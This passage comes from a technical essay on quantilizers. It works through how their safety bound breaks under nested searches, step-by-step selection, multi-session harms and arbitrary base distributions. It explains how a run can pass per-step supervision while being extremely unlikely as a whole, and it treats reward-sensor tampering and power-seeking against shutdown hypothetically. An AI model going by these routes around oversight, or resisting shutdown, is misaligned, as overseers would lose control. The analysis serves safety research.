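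The guarantee also holds if the merged action is scored wrongly, because the proof of the bound doesn't use the scores. A designer could score "change the customer's account" by its best component, which gives 100 or 30 in the two cases. The program would then always choose the merged action and delete records 10% of the time, which is still within the limit. But it is odd to score an action by its best component unless the agent will be able to pick that component later, and the guarantee no longer applies to an agent that can.

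### Optimization inside a coarse action

Suppose the company lets the program write software as well as letters. Its employees spend 10% of their time writing programs, so the coarse action "write a program" has a base probability of 0.1. One in ten thousand of these programs would ruin the company. Then γ(B) is 0.1 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁵, and with q = 0.1, the bound is 10⁻⁴.

If "write a program" has the best score on the coarse list, the quantilizer chooses it every time. Its density ratio is 1/0.1 = 10, the maximum the definition allows. But this choice doesn't determine which program gets written. Suppose a separate component searches for the program with the highest proxy utility, and that program is harmful. The probability of catastrophe is then 1. The harmful program's density ratio is 100,000 rather than 10, so the bound was too low by a factor of 10,000.

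Every figure on the coarse list was right, including γ(B). The error was to assume that β(A), the catastrophic fraction of the programs people write, also describes the programs that the agent writes. For any fine action b inside a coarse action A, the density ratio is a product:

Q(b)/γ(b) = [Q(A)/γ(A)] × [Q(b given A)/γ(b given A)]

The quantilizer keeps the factor for choosing A at or below 1/q. The other factor, for filling in the details, is 1 if the agent draws them from γ and has no general limit if the agent maximizes.

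The agent can optimize inside a coarse action without maximizing. If it uses a quantilizer with quantile size q₁ to choose the coarse action and another with quantile size q₂ to choose a program inside it, the overall density ratio is at most 1/(q₁ × q₂). The agent could also draw k complete programs from γ and use the best one. The chance that a particular program is among k draws is at most k times its base probability, so this multiplies the ratio by at most k. The table applies these rules to the example, with q₁ = 0.1 and the harmful programs scoring highest.

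| How the agent chooses the program | Limit on the inner ratio | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Draws it from γ | 1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Takes the best of 10 draws from γ | 10 | about 10⁻³ |
| Quantilizes with q₂ = 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Maximizes over all programs | none | 1 |

A designer can treat 1/q as a budget for the whole system. If she can accept a density ratio of 1,000, she can use q₁ = 0.1 and q₂ = 0.01, or put all the optimization in one place and draw everything else from γ. Three layers with a quantile size of 0.1 each already use up the whole budget. (Cutting an action into successive steps in time, with a new quantile at each step, also multiplies ratios, and needs its own calculation.)

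A nested quantilizer can score lower than a single quantilizer with the same limit on its density ratio. Suppose a program can do either of two jobs, each with base probability 0.5. One job always scores 4. The other scores 10 in a tenth of cases and 0 in the rest, so its average is 1. A nested agent with q₁ = 0.5 and q₂ = 0.1 picks the job with the better average and scores 4. A single quantilizer over the complete actions with q = 0.05 has the same limit of 20, but it picks the cases that score 10. Taylor's optimality theorem implies that a single quantilizer never does worse than a nested one with the same limit, but nesting is convenient when engineers can't score complete actions.

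The same distinction complicates MIRI's reply to the worry about delegation to a maximizer. MIRI replies that γ can make such delegation rare. This works when the agent would have to draw the delegation itself from γ. If employees very rarely write a powerful optimizer and let it run unsupervised, an agent that draws its programs from γ will rarely do so either, and γ(B) can include the damage such programs would cause. But writing a program is ordinary work for an employee. When the agent's own machinery searches for the best program, the maximizer is already running inside an action that looks normal on the coarse list, so the rarity of delegation among employees offers no protection.

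Designers can easily create such systems by accident. A robot might quantilize over instructions such as "cross the room" and leave the leg movements to a controller trained for maximum speed. A scheduling assistant might quantilize over which tool to use, when one of the tools is a solver that finds the cheapest timetable. In both cases the designer can apply the bound to the high-level choice, but catastrophes usually depend on the low-level details. Anyone checking the guarantee has to trace the decision down to the system's final action and check at each level whether the choice came from γ or from a search.

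### Treating a distribution as the action

The line between what an agent does and what its environment does is partly a matter of convenience, so careful engineers may not be able to avoid these problems by finding the true actions and listing those. *Distributions as Actions* (He, Mahmood and White, 2025) moves this line deliberately, so that one reinforcement learning method can handle all kinds of action. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards, normally computes a probability for each possible action, or the mean and variance of a continuous one, and then draws an action at random. The paper instead treats the probabilities, or the mean and variance, as the action, and the random draw as part of the environment.

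Treating the choice of a distribution as the action doesn't change the physical behaviour. The reward for choosing a distribution is the average reward of the actions drawn from it, and He and colleagues prove, under some smoothness conditions, that an agent's behaviour has the same expected return in both descriptions. The new description helps mathematically because its actions form a continuous range even where the original ones were a few separate moves, so gradient-based methods can be used. However, the agent must learn to evaluate whole distributions, which can be harder than evaluating single moves.

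A quantilizer could also work with actions of this kind, given a base distribution over the parameters, the numbers that specify each distribution. It would rank the parameter settings by average proxy utility and draw one from the top fraction q, so each setting would be at most 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. If the chosen distribution is then sampled as specified, every email or movement is also at most 1/q times as likely as it would be with parameters drawn from the base distribution. The bound therefore holds even though these actions overlap, in that many different settings can lead to the same email.

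But the clerks' records don't determine a base distribution over parameters. Suppose they show that clerks delete a customer's data in 1% of cases. If every clerk does so 1% of the time, the base distribution contains a single setting, and the quantilizer can only imitate it, with a 1% probability of deletion at any q. If instead one clerk in a hundred always deletes the data and the others never do, and deletion has the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 adopts that clerk's habit 10% of the time. Both cases have the same frequency of deletion in the records and the same bound of 0.1, but the probability of catastrophe differs by a factor of ten.

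The random draw gives no protection if the agent maximizes over the parameters, as the learning method of He and colleagues is meant to do. They note that in the standard model of these problems, at least one best policy is always deterministic. A successful maximizer can therefore choose parameters that put all the probability on one action, and the environment will draw that action every time. In their scheme, the designer can choose whether the agent sees which action the environment drew. Anyone checking the safety bound needs to know this action, because a log of parameters alone does not record which emails were sent.

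## Choosing how long a stretch of behaviour counts as one action

To settle a complaint, the correspondence program might open the customer's file, check a payment, draft a reply and send it. A designer can quantilize each step separately or treat the whole sequence as one action. In both cases γ comes from the same clerks' behaviour, and she may use the same q, but the two guarantees can differ by many orders of magnitude.

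### Ten uncommon steps in a row

Call one complete run of a task an episode, and suppose it has T steps. The probability of an episode is a product of the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far, and the probability of each response from the environment. The environment responds in the same way to the quantilizer as to a clerk, so its factors cancel when we compare the two:

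Q(episode)/γ(episode) = the product over all steps of Q(action given history)/γ(action given history)

If the agent quantilizes each step, every factor on the right is at most 1/q, so their product is at most (1/q)^T. If it quantilizes over whole episodes, the ratio on the left is at most 1/q, however long the episode is.

Suppose that ruining the company takes ten steps, and that a clerk would take the dangerous action 5% of the time at each step. The base probability of the whole sequence is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. If the quantilizer chooses whole episodes with q = 0.1, the probability of catastrophe is at most about 10⁻¹². If it chooses each step separately with q = 0.1, it can take the dangerous action with probability 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 at each step. The probability of catastrophe can then reach 0.5¹⁰, or about 10⁻³, which is a billion times the limit for whole episodes. With q = 0.05 per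 step, catastrophe could be certain. A supervisor who checked the steps one at a time would see only actions that clerks take 5% of the time.

The step-by-step agent reaches its limit only if the dangerous action scores highest at every step. The exponent is the number of steps on which the catastrophe depends. If the catastrophe occurs whenever the agent takes the 5% action at three particular steps, regardless of what it does at the other seven, the factor is 10³ rather than 10¹⁰.

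Language models make the problem more extreme because they write text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. With a per-token quantile size of 0.9, no token becomes more than 1.11 times as likely, but a text of 1,000 tokens can become (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶, times as likely. The bound then gives no protection against any catastrophe with a base mass above 10⁻⁴⁶. Many language models already run with a filter of this strength, top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens, and their text stays ordinary. But a quantilizer ranks tokens by a proxy utility instead of by probability, and that utility may favour the same unusual result at every token.

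### A gentler push at every step

A designer can restore the limit of 1/q for a whole episode of T steps by using a quantile size of q^(1/T) at each step, because T factors of (1/q)^(1/T) multiply to 1/q. With q = 0.1, the quantile size at each step is 0.794 for ten steps and 0.9977 for a thousand.

The agent then becomes much less useful. Suppose each step of a task independently goes well with probability 1/2 under γ, and the proxy utility is the number of steps that go well. The table compares three agents whose density ratio for the whole episode is at most 10.

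| Agent | Average score, 10 steps | Average score, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates γ | 5 | 500 |
| Quantilizes each step with 0.1^(1/T) | 6.3 | 501 |
| Quantilizes whole episodes with q = 0.1 | 7.7 | 528 |

The repaired agent gains little more than one point over imitation at either length. It must stay within the ratio of 10 even when every step goes well, and only that episode reaches the ratio. A ten-step episode with six good steps is only 1.2 times as likely under this agent as under γ, so most of the allowance goes unused. The episode quantilizer uses the full allowance on every episode it keeps.

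As with nested choices, the agent needn't divide the allowance equally among the steps. If two of ten steps determine how well the task goes, the agent can use a quantile size of 0.32 at those two and imitate at the other eight.

Quantilizing whole episodes avoids this waste, but the agent has to compare complete episodes before it acts out any of them. It can do this with text, which does no harm until somebody receives it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) describes a method that limits how much more likely an optimized policy can make an action than a safe reference policy does. An action can be a complete answer or protein sequence. The method uses records of the safe policy's behaviour to determine how high the limit can be for a given tolerated risk, and the agent enforces the limit by drawing candidates and rejecting some. A moderate limit even improved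 the search for useful molecules, because the optimizer wasted fewer tests on infeasible ones. But a harm with a base probability of 10⁻⁹ will almost certainly be missing from the records, so the method suits frequent errors better than rare catastrophes.

An agent acting in the world can't undo an episode it dislikes or control how the environment responds, so it has to choose a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation that might come up. Carey states that, to apply the theory to his multi-step tasks, an action must be a whole policy and the reward must be the total for an episode. His quantilizers approximated this by ranking complete recorded runs and learning to imitate the best ones.

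A perfect imitator of the best runs would keep the limit of 1/q even though it acts one step at a time, if it remembers the run so far. Without that memory, it can combine steps from different runs. Suppose half the clerks copy a file to the archive on Monday and delete the original on Tuesday, while the other half do neither. No clerk deletes an uncopied file, but an imitator that can't tell on Tuesday what it did on Monday does so 25% of the time.

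### Evidence from language-model agents

Engineers who train language-model agents also have to choose what counts as one action. Their reinforcement learning methods usually compare the updated model with its previous version and discourage large changes in the ratio of the probabilities the two assign to an action, mainly to keep training stable. As with a quantilizer, the ratio for a sequence is the product of the ratios for its steps, so small changes at each step can compound into a large change over a long sequence. These methods don't provide a quantilizer's guarantee, however, because the previous version may be unsafe and clipping, the usual technique, only removes the incentive to go past the limit.

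According to *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), engineers avoid the exact ratio for a whole response because the per-token ratios multiply, which makes estimates based on it very noisy. The method GSPO uses the geometric mean of the per-token ratios instead. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GSPO allows this mean to deviate from 1 by on the order of 10⁻⁴, while GRPO, a common method that works token by token, allows deviations on the order of 10⁻¹. At the upper limit, the exact ratio for a 1,000-token response would be about 1.1 under GSPO and 10⁴¹ under GRPO.

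GSPO's tight setting therefore works much like q^(1/T), but only for one range of lengths. At 100,000 tokens it would allow a ratio of about 22,000. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* shrinks the allowance roughly in proportion to 1/√t as the number of tokens t grows, but keeping the total ratio constant would require 1/t. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a variant that gives the tokens in each trajectory, or complete run, a shared budget, so one token can change more if others change less. But that budget is proportional to the length of the run, so doubling the length squares the permitted ratio.

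Other methods limit an average divergence. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) converts a limit δ on the divergence per token into a limit for a whole turn of up to L tokens, under which the probability of any event can change by at most √(Lδ/2). With δ = 10⁻⁴ and L = 1,000, the maximum change is about 0.22. This bound grows far more slowly with L than a power of 1/q does, but it limits the difference between probabilities rather than their ratio, so on its own it would allow an event's probability to rise from one in a billion to about 22%.

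The clearest measurements come from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which compares a model before and after reinforcement learning on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each action's score was the negative logarithm of its probability under the original model, so less likely actions scored higher. The trained model's actions averaged 12.20 and the original model's 10.25, and the two ranges overlapped substantially. Over a complete successful run by the trained model, however, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities reached about 228 (a ratio of about 10⁹⁹), compared with 26 for the original model's successful runs.

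That figure overstates the danger, because it applies to the exact text of a run, including the model's written reasoning. Small changes in style at each token would multiply to an enormous ratio even if the agent did nothing new. The ratio for an event such as "the agent deletes the database" could be close to 1. Still, the comparison shows that a run can look nearly normal when each action is checked separately, even though the original model would almost never produce that run.

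Some of the usefulness also appears only in whole runs. When Zhu and colleagues put both models in the same situations in two other tasks, the trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in a grid game. After errors, it chose the better action about two thirds of the time. Holding the ratio for a whole run to 100 may remove some of that ability to recover, though these figures don't show how much of the shift was necessary for it.

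### A million episodes

Even an agent that quantilizes whole episodes will usually run many of them. MIRI reports that Taylor warned that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. How serious this is depends on whether a single episode can cause the harm.

If it is, the probabilities add. If γ(B) is 10⁻⁹ per episode and q is 0.01, each episode has at most a 10⁻⁷ chance of catastrophe, and a million episodes have a total of at most 0.1. A million episodes of pure imitation would have a total of about 0.001, so the agent is still at most 100 times as dangerous as the clerks. Taylor examined a case of this kind, a series of independent games in which both utility and cost add up. But a total risk of 0.1 may be too high. Reducing it to 0.001 at the same q would require a γ(B) of 10⁻¹¹ per episode, which is very hard to verify. The 0.1 bound also assumes that γ(B) stays at 10⁻⁹ throughout,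 which may not be true if earlier episodes have changed the circumstances or if engineers retrain the base model on the agent's outputs.

Other harms need several episodes. Suppose a fraud succeeds only if the program changes a supplier's bank details in one session, approves an invoice in another and cancels a confirmation call in a third. Clerks wrongly take each of these steps once in a thousand sessions, independently, so the base probability of all three is 10⁻⁹. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can take each step with probability 0.1 and all three with probability 0.001. That makes the fraud a million times as likely as under the base distribution, a factor of (1/q)³. An engineer who estimated γ(B) from single sessions might put it at zero, since no step does any damage alone.

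This can happen only if something makes the three errors more likely to occur together, such as a shared memory or a proxy utility that rewards all three sessions for the same later result. If the sessions can't communicate and each one's score depends only on an unrelated task, nothing favours that combination of errors. However, the density ratio alone can't rule the combination out.

The designer could instead quantilize once over policies for the entire deployment and let the chosen policy handle all million sessions. The ratio for everything that happens is then at most 1/q, including any harm spread over several sessions. In the additive example, the base mass for the whole deployment is about 0.001, and dividing by 0.01 gives 0.1 again, so the longer unit doesn't worsen the bound. It does make the quantilizer less useful, because a one-in-a-hundred selection is made only once for all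 million sessions. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* includes a version of its agent that picks at random among policies that reach high-reward states, instead of among the states themselves. The guarantee for that version can be much weaker, since the agent may spend most of its time travelling between those states.

### Kosoy's quantilal control

AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy found a more precise way to handle long sequences when the harm has a known structure. She considers a finite Markov decision process, which has finitely many states and actions, and in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Each state s has a known reward R(s). Later rewards count for less, by a factor λ per step.

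She assumes that the hidden harm has the same form as the reward. Each state has an unknown but never negative penalty P(s), and the penalties add up over time with the same discount as the reward. The agent knows that a reference policy σ, which plays the role of γ, has an average penalty of at most 1.

Let Z_π(s) be the share of discounted time that a policy π spends in state s, with Z_σ(s) the same for the reference policy. As in the game for a single decision, the adversary puts the whole penalty where the ratio is highest, so the value that π can guarantee is

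average reward of π − η × the largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)

where η converts penalties into units of reward. Kosoy calls a policy quantilal if it makes this guarantee as high as possible. If the reference policy spends 2% of its time in some state and the agent spends 30% there, the ratio is 15, and with η = 0.1 the agent subtracts at least 1.5 from its average reward. This subtraction takes the place of k/q, but the ratio compares time spent in states rather than exact sequences, so it doesn't automatically grow as a power of the number of steps.

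An agent can't distribute its time over states as it likes, because it may have to pass through one state to reach another. A quantilal policy therefore isn't simply the top fraction of the reference policy. Kosoy proves that a quantilal policy always exists and that, with this form of discounting, its rule for choosing actions can depend only on the current state, not on the time or how the agent got there. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random.

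In *computing an exact quantilal policy*, she finds such a policy with a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are the guarantee V and, for each state and action, the share of time φ(s, a) that the agent spends in s and takes a. The shares must be non-negative and add up to 1. They must also balance, so that the time spent in each state equals what the starting point and the moves from other states supply. The program forbids any time in states that σ never visits. For every other state s, it requires

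V ≤ average reward − η × (total time in s)/Z_σ(s)

and then makes V as large as possible. The resulting policy takes action a in state s with probability φ(s, a) divided by the total time in s.

The method depends on a state description that includes everything relevant to the harm. For the ten-step catastrophe, the state must record how many of the dangerous steps the agent has already taken. The final state would then be extremely rare under σ, and a policy that visited it often would have a very weak guarantee. If the state recorded only the current step, no penalty on states could represent the catastrophe. The designer could use the full history as the state, but the number of histories grows exponentially with length, and the ratios would again be those of exact sequences. The linear program also needs the transition probabilities, which nobody has for an agent that writes emails or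 runs commands on the open internet. I think the result is most useful for small, well-understood systems, and as a precise statement of what a designer must know before she can avoid the power of T.

### Token, tool call, message, session or policy

The table describes a hypothetical language-model agent whose typical session contains 20,000 tokens, 50 tool calls (requests to run a command or another program) and 10 messages to a person. For each unit, it gives the quantile size needed to keep the ratio for the session at or below 100, and the ratio the designer would permit by using 0.5 per unit instead.

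| Unit | Number per session | Quantile size for a session ratio of 100 | Session ratio at 0.5 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 20,000 | 0.9998 | about 10⁶⁰²⁰ |
| Tool call | 50 | 0.91 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Message | 10 | 0.63 | about 1,000 |
| Session | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |

The unit should be long enough to contain all the steps that a catastrophe needs, which is a strong reason not to select token by token. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) compares probabilities over K tokens at once because a step of reasoning is right or wrong as a block. Similarly, a single token is almost never harmful, and a person would struggle to score one.

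A tool call is a sensible unit if one command can do all the damage, as with deleting a database. The agent can draw many complete commands from γ and score them before running any. If the damage takes five commands, the designer has to either allow for the risk being multiplied by up to the fifth power of 1/q or divide the allowed increase among the commands. A message is a sensible unit for a service that answers separate questions, where each reply is complete and later replies can't build on it.

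For longer tasks, the session is the safer unit, but the agent needs a good simulation to compare sessions in advance. Errors in the simulation cause errors in the scores, but the bound still holds as long as the agent draws its policies from γ. γ(B) is also harder to estimate, because a company has far fewer records of whole sessions than of single commands. If the designer has neither a simulator nor a set of trusted policies, they can quantilize the one or two most important decisions in each session and let the agent imitate γ for the rest.

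The safety bound covers harm that builds up across sessions only if the choice of a policy counts as one action. If an agent keeps notes from one session to the next, or several copies of it share a workspace, the designer has to count all the connected sessions as one stretch of behaviour, even if the software starts a new log for each one.

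## Base distributions that count options or program lengths

In the correspondence examples, γ mostly came from records of what clerks do. A designer without such records can compute a base distribution from the description of the problem alone. She can give every option on a list the same weight, or give more weight to behaviour that a short computer program can produce. But γ(B) then depends on how she wrote the list or which programming language she chose, so a rewrite that changes nothing in the world can move the bound from 1% to 91%.

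### Equal weight for every entry

Suppose a list has 1,000 options, one of them is catastrophic, and q = 0.1. The table shows how the bound changes when the designer splits some options and gives every entry on the new list the same weight.

| List | Entries | γ(B) | Bound on P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1% |
| Catastrophe split into 100 variants | 1,099 | 0.091 | 91% |
| Catastrophe split into 111 variants | 1,110 | 0.1 | 100% |
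| Each harmless option split into ten | 9,991 | 0.0001 | 0.1% |

Each new entry gets full weight, so these splits are not consistent re-descriptions. Each bound in the table is still correct for an agent that samples from the corresponding list. If the catastrophe has the highest proxy utility, an agent using the original list causes it 1% of the time, and an agent using the list with 100 variants causes it 91% of the time.

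In the last row, splitting every harmless option into ten cuts the risk by a factor of ten without changing how the harmless options compare with one another. But the designer can do this only if she knows which options are harmless, and if she knows that, she could remove the catastrophic option instead.

Theorists of choice met the same problem decades before anyone proposed quantilizers. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce suggested that a person's odds of picking one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer. Under his rule, each option has a fixed value, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total value. The economist Gérard Debreu objected in a review of Luce's book, with an example involving a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors.

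Economists now usually give this example with buses. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, so the car and the bus have equal values. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. Luce's rule gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3, so the commuter would drive only a third of the time. But a bus's color should hardly affect whether people drive, so one would expect probabilities of 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus.

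Equal weighting is Luce's rule with the same value for every option. Unequal values don't solve the problem. Suppose a designer fits Luce's rule to records in which clerks settle 1% of complaints by deleting the customer's data. If she then adds nine more ways to delete the data, each with the same value as the first, the rule's probability of deletion rises from 1% to 0.10/1.09, or about 9.2%, although the clerks' behavior hasn't changed.

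We can test Luce's rule by counting how many commuters still drive, but no such count could show that equal weights are wrong, because equal weights don't describe anybody's behaviour.

### One flywheel on four scales

A continuous quantity has no list of entries to count, but "equally likely" is still ambiguous. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed this in 1889 with the problem of finding the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle.

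If both ends of the chord are random points on the circumference, the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3. The other end has to fall on the opposite third of the circle when one end is at a corner of the triangle. If the chord's distance from the centre is random, the probability is 1/2, because the chord is long enough when it passes within half a radius of the centre. If the chord's midpoint is a random point in the disc, the probability is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall inside a circle with a quarter of the disc's area. All three are reasonable ways to draw a chord at random.

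A quantilizer that controls a machine has the same problem. Let x be the speed of a flywheel, a heavy wheel that stores energy by spinning, as a fraction of its maximum speed. The wheel bursts when x is above 0.9. One engineer gives equal weight to equal ranges of speed. A second gives equal weight to equal ranges of stored energy, which is proportional to x². A third uses equal ranges of the logarithm of speed, starting at x = 0.001. A fourth lists every value between 0 and 1 that the computer can store in a standard 32-bit format and gives each the same weight.

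| Equal weight on | γ(B) | Bound with q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, x | 10% | 50% |
| Energy, x² | 19% | 95% |
| Log x, from 0.001 | 1.5% | 7.6% |
| Every 32-bit value from 0 to 1 | 0.16% | 0.8% |

The fourth engineer gets such a low figure because computers store small numbers much more finely than large ones. Most of the values on her list are extremely close to zero, so most of her flywheels barely turn. The third engineer's figure depends on where her scale starts. If she started at one millionth instead of one thousandth, γ(B) would fall by half, to 0.76%.

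Unlike the designer who converted degrees to radians, each engineer builds a new distribution with equal weights on her own scale. If the second engineer had correctly converted the first engineer's distribution to energy, she would also have got 10%. But they would first have to agree on that distribution, and the only reason to choose it is a preference for speed over energy.

A physical symmetry sometimes justifies giving options equal probability, as with the six interchangeable faces of a fair die. Slow and fast flywheels are not physically interchangeable, and neither are sending an invoice and deleting a database.

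### A guarantee that counts states

Some published results about quantilizers count things in this way. One is the guarantee in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, whose agent settles in a random state with an observed reward at or above a threshold δ. If f is the fraction of states in which the reward reading is wrong, the best threshold limits the agent's average loss to

1 − (1 − √f)²

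on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss is the true reward the agent misses compared with an agent that knows where the readings are wrong.

The proof is Taylor's argument with equal weights on states. Everitt and colleagues assume that, for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a reward below δ, so good states are common. At least a fraction 1 − δ then lie above the threshold, so 1 − δ takes the place of q, and the chance of picking a corrupt state is at most f/(1 − δ). In the worst case, the agent gets a reward of 0 in a corrupt state and δ in any other, for an average of δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ)). This is highest at δ = 1 − √f, which gives the formula above.

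One of their examples is a household robot that discovers its reward sensor short-circuits when it stands in the shower. Suppose the house has 1,000 states and only the shower is corrupt, which gives the earlier limit of about 0.06. Now suppose an engineer adds a water thermometer whose reading varies only in the shower, where it can take 100 values. This splits the shower into 100 states and leaves the other 999 unchanged, so the limit rises to 0.51. If the engineer instead adds a sensor that splits every state except the shower into ten, the limit falls to 0.02. The limit changes even though the house and the faulty reward sensor are the same in all three cases.

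Everitt and colleagues address duplicate actions in a small example. One action leads to a sound state with an observed reward just below 1, and many others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. With 100 actions, an agent that picks actions at random ends up in the corrupt state 99% of the time. Softmax does at least as badly, because it gives slightly more weight to the actions that lead there. The quantilizing agent draws a state instead of an action, so it picks each state half the time. A quantilizer with equal weights on actions would lack this advantage, since 99 of the actions share the top score. Drawing states helps only if the corrupt state is listed as a single state. If the description distinguished nine versions of it, the agent would end up in one of them 90% of the time.

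Their experiments show how much the agent's true reward depends on the number of goal tiles. The agent moves around a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles have a true reward of 0.9. Q-learning, a standard method that maximizes observed reward, never averaged more than about 0.03 in true reward. With a threshold of 0.8, the quantilizing agent averaged 0.05 with one goal tile, 0.50 with two and 0.77 with four. An even draw among the tiles above the threshold would give 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72, so with one goal tile the agent did far worse than the theory suggests. By the same calculation, cutting the corrupt tile into four smaller ones would remove much of the benefit of having four goals.

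Drawing at random from high-scoring policies would bring the duplicates back. If there are many ways to reach and leave a single corrupt state, most high-scoring policies may collect their reward there, and a random draw among them only determines which route the agent takes. Everitt and colleagues deal with this by choosing policies that get their reward from non-overlapping sets of states and drawing each with probability proportional to the size of its set, so fifty routes to the same corrupt state count once. They present this version for theoretical purposes only, because it requires estimating the value of every policy. It also still relies on someone's division of the world into states.

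### Larger sets of outcomes

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves a more general result about equal weights. In its main example, from the video game Pac-Man, the player can die at once, or survive and get a cherry or an apple. The three values of any utility function, such as 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. A maximizer chooses a fruit under four of the assignments and death under two, because two of the three outcomes are fruits.

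By the theorem, a similar tendency holds for quantilizers whose base distribution gives every outcome the same weight. Suppose one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, meaning roughly that swapping outcomes can turn the smaller set into n separate parts of the larger one. Then, for any utility function, at least n times as many rearrangements lead the quantilizer to favour the larger set as lead it to favour the smaller. In the Pac-Man example with q = 2/3, the quantilizer keeps the two best outcomes and picks each half the time. It always chooses a fruit if death scores lowest, and is equally likely to choose death or a fruit under the other four arrangements, so it never favours death.

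The paper's title refers to the fact that a system can usually reach more outcomes if it avoids shutdown or gains resources. This is a problem for a designer who weights outcomes equally. Suppose a system could bring about 1,000 final outcomes, and 990 of them require it to stop people from switching it off. The base mass of resisting shutdown is then 0.99, and no choice of q gives a useful limit on it.

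The importance of this result depends on where the list of outcomes came from. If the Pac-Man list had a separate entry for death by each of the game's four ghosts, there would be four death outcomes and two fruit outcomes. By the same theorem, the quantilizer would then favour death under at least twice as many rearrangements as it favours fruit. "Most" also refers to rearranged utility functions, which may not resemble the goals designers write.

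The result for quantilizers also requires the base distribution to weight the options equally. If it instead gives death a probability of 0.9 and each of the two fruits 0.05, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 is more likely to choose death than fruit under all six rearrangements. If the designer can find a base distribution that strongly favours shutting down when asked, it could reverse the tendency in the same way.

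### Does a safe policy have many safe neighbours?

Equal weights on outcomes and equal weights on movements produce very different agents. The Pac-Man paper compares this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. Most random movements achieve nothing. A humanoid robot given random motor commands would twitch on the floor. If only one command sequence in 10³⁰ made coffee, a quantilizer would need a q of around 10⁻³⁰ to make coffee reliably.

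Such a small q can still give a useful bound, because catastrophic sequences are rare too. If every sequence has the same weight and q is just large enough to include all the high-scoring sequences, then γ(B)/q is the number of catastrophic sequences divided by the number of high-scoring ones. The bound is therefore useful only if high-scoring sequences outnumber catastrophic ones.

One hopeful suggestion is that the designer only needs to ensure that one safe, high-scoring policy exists. Small variations on it should also be safe and score well, so the top quantile should contain many safe policies. For example, she could ask a robot for a single paperclip, give no credit for a second, and leave steel and simple tools within its reach. People can work out how to make a paperclip with these, so she can be fairly confident that a safe way to get the full score exists.

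The suggestion also depends on how much error in their settings safe and catastrophic policies can tolerate. Suppose a policy has ten settings, each between 0 and 1. The safe policy still works if every setting is within 0.01 of its ideal value, so its neighbourhood takes up 0.02¹⁰ of the space, or about 10⁻¹⁷. A catastrophic policy with the same score works if every setting is within 0.05, so its neighbourhood takes up 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. The dangerous neighbours then outnumber the safe ones by about ten million to one. If the tolerances were swapped, the safe neighbours would outnumber the dangerous ones by the same ratio. With a hundred settings, the ratio would be about 10⁷⁰ to one.

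Harmful policies can therefore have many neighbours too, and small differences in tolerance for error decide the outcome, which could favour either kind. Everitt and colleagues speculate that policies for taking over one's own reward sensor may be rare, since this may require a very deliberate sequence of actions. They also note that in the boat race, circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent that accepted the lower score could choose from a wide range of winning policies. But an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can reach a harmful goal from many different starting points, which makes harmful policies more tolerant of error.

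A designer can try to shift the balance by making the safe method more tolerant of error, for instance by giving the robot tools that work even when held badly. But measuring the balance still means counting settings on some scale, as with the flywheel, and the result depends on the scale.

### Weighting by program length

If every option on a list gets equal weight, anyone can change the probabilities by adding entries. Another approach fixes the list by including every program in some programming language, and gives each program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. No complete program may be the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. The base probability of a behaviour is the total weight of the programs that produce it.

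Weighting programs by length handles trivial variations better than equal weights do. If a designer thinks of 100 variants of a dangerous program, each with ten extra bits, each variant has 1/1,024 of the original's weight, so together they add just under 10%. The full list of programs already includes these variants, so thinking of them doesn't change the distribution.

The weights depend on the language, however. Suppose the shortest program that produces a certain catastrophe has 40 bits, and that longer ones add little weight. Then γ(B) is about 2⁻⁴⁰, and with q = 10⁻⁶ the limit on P(B) is about 10⁻⁶. A second language has a built-in command for one of the steps, which shortens the program to 20 bits, a saving equal to two and a half characters of ordinary text. In that language, γ(B) is about 2⁻²⁰ and the limit is 0.95.

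A standard theorem limits how much the length of the shortest program for a behaviour can differ between two general-purpose languages. A programmer can write an interpreter for the first language in the second, so the shortest program is longer in the second by at most the length of the interpreter. In forecasting, a difference bounded by a constant matters less as data accumulate, but a safety bound has no data to correct it. If the interpreter has 10,000 bits, the theorem allows the values of γ(B) under the two languages to differ by a factor of about 10³⁰¹⁰.

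No program can calculate the weights exactly either, because no general method can decide whether a given program will ever finish. A practical version would have to stop programs after a time limit, and the choice of limit would also affect γ(B).

### Quantile size as a number of bits

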